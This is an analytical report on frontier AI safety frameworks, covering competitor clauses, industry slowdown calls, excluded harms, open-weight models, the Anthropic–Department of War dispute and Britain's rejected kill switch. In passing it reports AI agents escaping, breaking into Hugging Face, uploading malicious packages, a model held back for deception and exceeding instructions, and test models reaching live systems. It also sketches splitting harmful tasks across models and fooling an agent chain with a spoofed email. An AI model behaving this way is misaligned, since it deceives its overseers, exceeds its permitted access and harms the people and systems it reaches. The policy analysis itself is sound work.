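With four rivals instead of two, a rise of just over a quarter of a point each is enough to outweigh the full point of risk Calder would remove by stopping. A pause rarely removes a developer's whole risk, because its existing models stay on sale and it eventually starts again. If Calder comes back with better safeguards and poses 0.6 points of risk instead of 1, it has removed only 0.4. Two rivals would cancel that reduction by adding 0.2 points each, and four would cancel it by adding 0.1 each.

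Nobody has measured the rise. It would help to know whether rivals release models sooner or test them less when a competitor stops, whether the competitor's customers wait or move to models with weaker filters, and whether rivals copy its precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. This supports Anthropic's belief that it has influence to lose. It also suggests that rivals might copy a pause, although a filter costs much less than a pause.

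Researchers could treat OpenAI's pauses in July and September 2026 as natural experiments, comparing how quickly other companies released models, and how well their safeguards held, before and after each pause. But those pauses lasted only days or weeks, so the comparison would show little about the effects of a long pause.

### Clauses about competitors

The three best-known frameworks all let a company change how much protection it provides in response to a rival's conduct, but under different conditions. OpenAI states its conditions in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google states its own in its 2026 Frontier Safety Framework.

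| Developer | When a rival's conduct can count | What the developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Judge that weaker safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Any time it judges residual risk or security, since it considers what rival models offer and may accept security that matches theirs | Judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
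| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little | Publish how it compares with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest as written, because a rival has to do something specific first. Google can take competitors into account in an ordinary release decision. Anthropic has the strongest disclosure rules. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the Risk Report.

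Even OpenAI's conditions could let every developer's standards slip. Suppose 100 people a year want help with a weapon, and each goes to whichever of three models has the weakest filter. Calder and its rivals, Harrow and Finch, all have filters that stop 95 of the 100 people, so five get help.

Harrow then rushes out a model whose filter stops only 50. Everyone goes to Harrow, and 50 people get help. Calder notices that its own strict filter now only inconveniences legitimate biologists, and loosens it to stop 60. No additional people get help, because they were all using Harrow's model already. Calder announces the change and is still more protective than Harrow, so it has met all of OpenAI's conditions. Finch does the same.

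Now Harrow considers repairing its filter. If Calder and Finch had kept their filters strong, the repair would have cut the number of people who get help from 50 to 5. But because their filters are weak too, the people Harrow refuses would move to Calder or Finch, and 40 would still get help. Each developer can truthfully say that its own weak filter adds little or nothing to the total risk, yet together they have let through eight to ten times as many people as they would have with strong filters.

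Not all real attackers find the weakest model, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but Calder's looser filter would also have helped some attackers straight away. A company could limit the damage by giving any relaxation an expiry date, or by promising to reverse it once the rival restores its safeguards. It could also measure its marginal risk against a world in which rivals had kept their safeguards.

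### The calls for a slowdown

By June 2026, Anthropic had begun asking for a joint way to stop. That month, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, proposed a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow or pause together, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles (Quartz, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

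On 12 September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei published an essay saying the industry should slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, and argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would help their companies agree on standards and a pace, and those governments would seek to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

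Sam Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

OpenAI paused training later that month because an agent had escaped, not because the companies had agreed on a pace. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and invited METR to examine its internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown during that year. On 19 November the company completed the largest stock market listing on record. The same day, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing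 the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No incident prompted the training delay, and no rival had agreed to match it.

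Anthropic was now slowing down alone, which is awkward for the argument it made in February. The two positions are compatible if the stop is shorter than the company's lead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which also suggests how long one of them could stop without falling behind. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although share prices move for many reasons. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count, but it's more than he expected.

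Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't describe the evidence that would change his mind, so his statement is much vaguer than the 2023 promise.

OpenAI published its proposal for shared safety thresholds hours later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and Anews reports that the company asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

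### Matching, checking and regulating

Developers could promise to stop if their rivals do. Anthropic's promise to delay models that can automate research is a version of this, but it applies only if the company has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, but only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and it need not delay anything in the meantime.

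If every company waits for the others to stop, they can all keep the promise without stopping. Setting a date would help, because each company could promise to pause on 1 March if the others had signed the same promise by 1 February, and none would have to go first. Competition law may prevent such an agreement, since rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei asked the government for waivers for this reason.

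Each company would then have to know whether the others had stopped. Embedded evaluators could confirm that no large training run had started. But thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given evaluators full employee access, because both have trade secrets to protect. This limit matters less for confirming a pause, since an evaluator could check how much computing power a company was using without learning its methods.

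OpenAI's proposed thresholds are harder to check. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

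Regulation deals with the problem most directly, because a company that has to stop by law knows that its domestic rivals must too. Anthropic's voluntary wait before using a new model in AI research is 14 days, but Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days for everyone. A company will apparently accept a wait at least four times as long if its competitors have to do the same.

Williams and Freund argued in the spring that by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong rules. Anthropic's policy already said that outside bodies should decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October fell well short of that. The law Amodei outlined in November comes closer, since under it government agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to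 go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind American ones. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) judged that a long, enforced global pause that included some computing hardware would reduce risk significantly, but that a Western pause limited to large training runs would have more ambiguous effects. If Amodei's estimate is right, American companies could stop together for a few months and stay ahead, but a stop of a year or more would need China's agreement. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

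## Harms, actors and systems outside the frameworks' reach

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue because Congress has no authority over them, however the law is worded. California's law also leaves out many developers, since only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework, but legislators could close that gap by lowering the threshold. Getting past a limit on jurisdiction requires a different institution, such as a treaty. Otherwise, people have to prepare for the harm instead of preventing it.

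### What OpenAI's criteria leave out

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. The table gives an example of what each criterion excludes. The examples are invented, except for nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it can exclude | Could a redraft include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace how the ability would lead to severe harm | A danger nobody has thought of | Only through a general clause like Microsoft's, and someone still has to notice the danger |
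| Measurable | Tests can closely track the danger | Help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI can't fully study without classified information | Yes, with a precaution that applies until a test exists |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack that kills 500 people | Yes, by lowering the figures |
| Net new | People could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021 | A scam that criminals already ran just as cheaply and widely | Yes, though the model may add little to the harm |
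| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Job losses that build up over years and that governments could ease | On paper, but one company's release decision has little control over them |

An existing kind of harm can meet the "net new" criterion if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for people who couldn't have managed it before. A slow harm can meet the last criterion if nobody could undo it. A gradual loss of human influence over government might therefore meet the last criterion, though it would probably fail the measurement criterion.

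### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had thresholds for persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI removed them in version 2, in April 2025. It wrote that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not specify which one it failed. It now relies mainly on usage rules, which bar customers from using its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby. Its investigators also look for covert influence operations, and it supports a technical standard for recording where images and videos came from.

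Measurement is a real difficulty here. Suppose that talking to a chatbot moves 1 voter in 200 from one candidate to the other. Among 10 million users, 50,000 people would switch, which could decide a close election. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small shift from an even split, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, testers would need this many people in each of two groups:

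(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, and 0.005 is the shift. Calder, the invented developer, needed only sixty volunteers for its biology test because it was looking for a much larger effect.

The argument about societal solutions is less convincing. Protection against a pandemic also depends on society, so OpenAI's framework pairs a halt at the Critical biology threshold with a promise to support pandemic preparedness. OpenAI could have treated persuasion the same way. Others have already drafted ways to close this gap. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

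OpenAI defends a narrow scope by arguing that a high bar gives the worst dangers the attention they deserve, while its other safety work covers lesser ones. A narrow scope also limits false alarms. If each threshold wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe models, independently of the others, five thresholds would flag about 23 per cent of safe models and twenty would flag about 64 per cent. A company that had to stop that often would soon find reasons to ignore the thresholds.

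Critics can answer that OpenAI's other policies don't give these harms a comparable stopping point. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and exceeding instructions, so its staff evidently believe that a danger without a threshold can justify a delay. Crossing a threshold also doesn't have to trigger a halt. Google's tracked levels cover harms that are significant but not severe, and researchers at Berkeley have recommended thresholds for discrimination. A persuasion threshold that required closer monitoring and published test results would do little damage if it was wrong.

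### Harms that no single release causes

Suppose Calder promises to hold back any model that would, by itself, put more than 1 per cent of a country's office workers out of work. It releases a model every three months, and each one costs 0.9 per cent of the remaining workers their jobs. After three years and twelve releases, the share who have lost their jobs is:

1 − 0.991^12 ≈ 0.10

One in ten office workers is out of work, even though Calder has kept its promise every time. Better drafting could fix this particular problem. If Calder had also capped the running total at 5 per cent, it would have had to hold back the sixth model.

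Calder is one of several developers selling similar models, so it can't tell which job losses its own model caused. Safeguards don't help, because customers are paying for the same ability that replaces the workers. Whether cheaper services are worth the lost jobs is a political question. Governments can tax, retrain workers and pay benefits, and voters can remove them if they choose badly, so they are better placed to decide than Calder's chief executive. Job losses are therefore outside the reach of company frameworks, though not of law.

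Dependence builds up in a similar way. The benefits office that let go 80 of its 100 caseworkers made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had. If every office does the same, a country can lose the ability to pay benefits without AI, although nobody decided that it should.

The most worrying version is the loss of human influence. Officials and managers may accept a system's advice because it is usually better than their own, until they are approving decisions they can no longer assess. Governments that get their revenue and work from machines may also have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen without any model escaping or breaking a rule. Sceptics can fairly reply that people have adapted to other powerful technologies and can change course while their institutions still work. But people need to keep the skills to change course.

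A rule about how AI is used could help more than a rule about its release. For example, a regulator might forbid a benefits office from automating further unless its remaining staff could handle all urgent claims for a month without the system. An inspector could run a drill to test whether they could.

### Developers and armies outside the rules

The Seoul commitments cover only the companies that signed them, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, did not sign. A law can bind companies that have not agreed to it. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. But a foreign developer with no customers, offices or assets in the EU can ignore an EU fine, even if its models harm people there.

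Many AI rules deliberately exempt armies and intelligence agencies. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the White House memorandum on federal agencies excludes national security systems. Governments defend such exemptions by citing secrecy and urgency. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states, so amending the Act might not be enough to remove its exemption. The US Congress has more freedom and could prohibit particular military uses by statute.

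### Anthropic and the Department of War

Where no law sets a limit, a supplier's contract may contain the only limit. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how effective such a limit is.

The department had used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, since March 2025. The terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov did record a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and might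 never have found out if the department had secretly broken the terms.

In autumn 2025, the Department of War demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for each. He thought frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons, although he accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He considered mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with it. Officials can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them from using AI to combine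 those records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

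The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a crucial supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department switch suppliers. That reply answers the complaint about a veto, because the department can still make its own decisions if it can buy elsewhere, but it would be weaker if every capable supplier insisted on the same terms.

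Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor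 that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it. Meanwhile, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

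If a red line exists only in a contract, a military customer can cross it without the supplier noticing. The supplier can make the line harder to cross by training it into the model, but if the Washington ruling stands, doing so gives the government a legal reason to exclude the product.

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in the agreement it reached with the department on 27 February. It accepted the words "all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff, and OpenAI says it can therefore verify for itself that nobody crosses the lines. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement.

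The contract's wording is weaker than the list. It prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, but in the published clause on weapons, only a directive about testing has a date. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about preventing mass surveillance misleading at best. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an added ban on deliberately monitoring Americans that explicitly covers the purchased data that had worried Amodei.

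Anthropic kept to its red line on surveillance under heavy pressure, but the red line bound only Anthropic. The US defence department could turn to OpenAI and xAI. Both had accepted its demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Suppliers' difficulty in detecting violations is a gap that better contracts could help close. But no supplier's policy can stop a government from buying elsewhere, so only a law that the courts were willing to enforce could prohibit the surveillance itself.

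Anthropic's experience also doesn't prove that other companies could afford to refuse. Its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time of the Washington ruling, and Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. A small supplier with one large military contract would be in a much weaker position.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

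Calder runs every copy of its model Tern, so it can filter the model's answers or switch it off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without contacting its developer, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and 99.9 per cent of them delete it after an urgent warning. A hundred people still have full copies, and any of them can put the model back online.

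Publishing the weights would also undo the safeguards on Calder's stronger model. These had stopped 80 per cent of would-be attackers and brought the estimated yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack down to 0.8 in 10,000. With the weights public, all fifty attackers could get the model's help, and the risk would return to 2 in 10,000, twice Calder's limit. It could rise further as people found better ways to use the model. If new tools let the model multiply an attacker's chance by six instead of four, the risk would reach 3 in 10,000, and Calder could no longer reduce it.

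No framework can remove this limit once the weights are public, but a framework can control the decision to publish them. OpenAI's framework treats releasing the weights of an existing model as a change that may require a new assessment. It also suggests that testers train such a model further, as an attacker would. A stricter rule would allow publication only if the risk would be acceptable even if every safeguard in the model failed.

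Users can run their own copies of open-weight models, so developers cannot recall these models or cut off access to them. Supporters value this independence. When American export controls interrupted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected. That is a good reason to publish models whose worst uses are tolerable, but it does not justify publishing a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

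### Systems whose parts all pass their tests

Imagine a manufacturer connects three AI agents. One summarises emails from suppliers, another uses the summaries to update the suppliers' records, and the last pays invoices. All three pass their tests. Then a fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agents accurately summarise the email, update the record and pay the fraudster. None has malfunctioned, but nobody assigned any of them to check who sent the email.

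A real incident had a similar structure. According to the opinion piece in TechRadar, Anthropic's testers told models they were in a simulation, which would have been true on an isolated network. But a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models reached live systems. Either the simulation claim or the internet connection alone might have done much less harm.

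Testing agents together would catch many such problems, and frameworks could require it. But nobody can test every combination. The number of ways to choose two or more components from twenty is:

2^20 − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555

Large groups of agents can also do things that a test of one agent wouldn't reveal. The agents in July's break-in at Hugging Face had built their own message board. TechRadar also reports that researchers attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages, uploaded in May to the software library RubyGems, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. Developers can test groups of agents, so a framework that leaves groups out has a gap.

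An attacker can also split a task between companies, asking one model to explain how a program works and another to write an innocent-looking script. Each company's filter receives only a harmless fragment. Developers could warn each other about suspicious customers, but they would have to pool everyone's conversations to detect every such plan, and few people would accept that.

A model's developer never sees most of the systems its customers build. As TechRadar's article points out, an application on servers in Frankfurt may depend on a model hosted elsewhere and on identity checks run from several other countries. The developer's framework can't cover all of these parts, but the organisation that assembles them can at least test the whole system and decide when to stop it.

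### Britain's rejected emergency power

Lord Clement-Jones proposed his kill switch as an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an earlier House of Commons amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres and computer systems. That amendment, Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), required a minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of computer systems, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that had not yet compromised anything.

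The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026. It pointed to models abroad and said that companies were responsible for making their products safe, that the bill already strengthened cyber defences, and that officials were considering more targeted measures. In February a minister had resisted other AI amendments because the bill did not single out any technology. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister said that singling one out would give undue priority to one source of risk.

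Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, partly agrees with the government. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes his warning that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". But the news site Arab48 reports that he considers kill switches better than nothing. He wants British politicians to focus on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would slow development.

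Models built abroad limit what Britain can do, but its lack of power to act at home is a gap in the law. The bill could easily avoid singling out AI by covering any computer system that was causing an emergency, whatever software it ran.

A harder objection is that people may notice an attack too late. According to Arab48, critics of the proposal point out that some attacks by AI agents went undetected for months and were largely over by the time anyone found them. An emergency power would therefore have to come with duties to monitor systems and report incidents quickly.

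The government's opposition made the amendment unlikely to pass but did not formally end the amendment's progress through Parliament. Less than three months later, Burnham called for an international compact based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. If Clement-Jones is right about the law, Burnham's ministers have no clear power to shut down a dangerous model running in a British data centre.
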